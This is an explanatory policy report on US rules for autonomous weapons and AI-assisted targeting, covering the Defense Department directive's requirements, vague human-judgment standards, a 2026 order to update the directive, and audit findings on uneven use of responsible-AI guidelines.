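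Developers of a covered system must make its controls easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status. They must test it under realistic conditions and retest the software after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit them. CNAS (2023) notes that this last requirement was new in 2023 and links it to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

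A strict reading of these duties could support a warning on mode change or a visible date on old data. But the directive mentions neither, and it doesn't require an independent check of a target's position or height. Its definition of *failure* gives more support for such measures because it includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and spoofing. Under that definition, a developer could not dismiss another reset like the one in 2001 as the user's problem. However, the directive defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level.

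The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point, and calls him "simply wrong". War on the Rocks explains that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives this for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval.

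The US directive requires all covered systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what is appropriate. Other Western standards are similarly vague. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. An officer who approves a target after a few seconds, using only the software's own data, does not obviously break any of these standards.

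In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", a risk that the 2023 text does not address directly. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for such systems.

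Separate Pentagon guidelines on "responsible AI" call for verification and real-time monitoring, but they are a memo rather than a binding instruction. Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after soldiers began to use it. The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

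Rules on civilian harm apply to a target regardless of which software proposed it. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, but prescribes no particular check. In April 2026, the US military added material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on AI to its targeting doctrine, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Pentagon has not released the document, and the latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new doctrine requires staff to find out when someone last verified a target's record.
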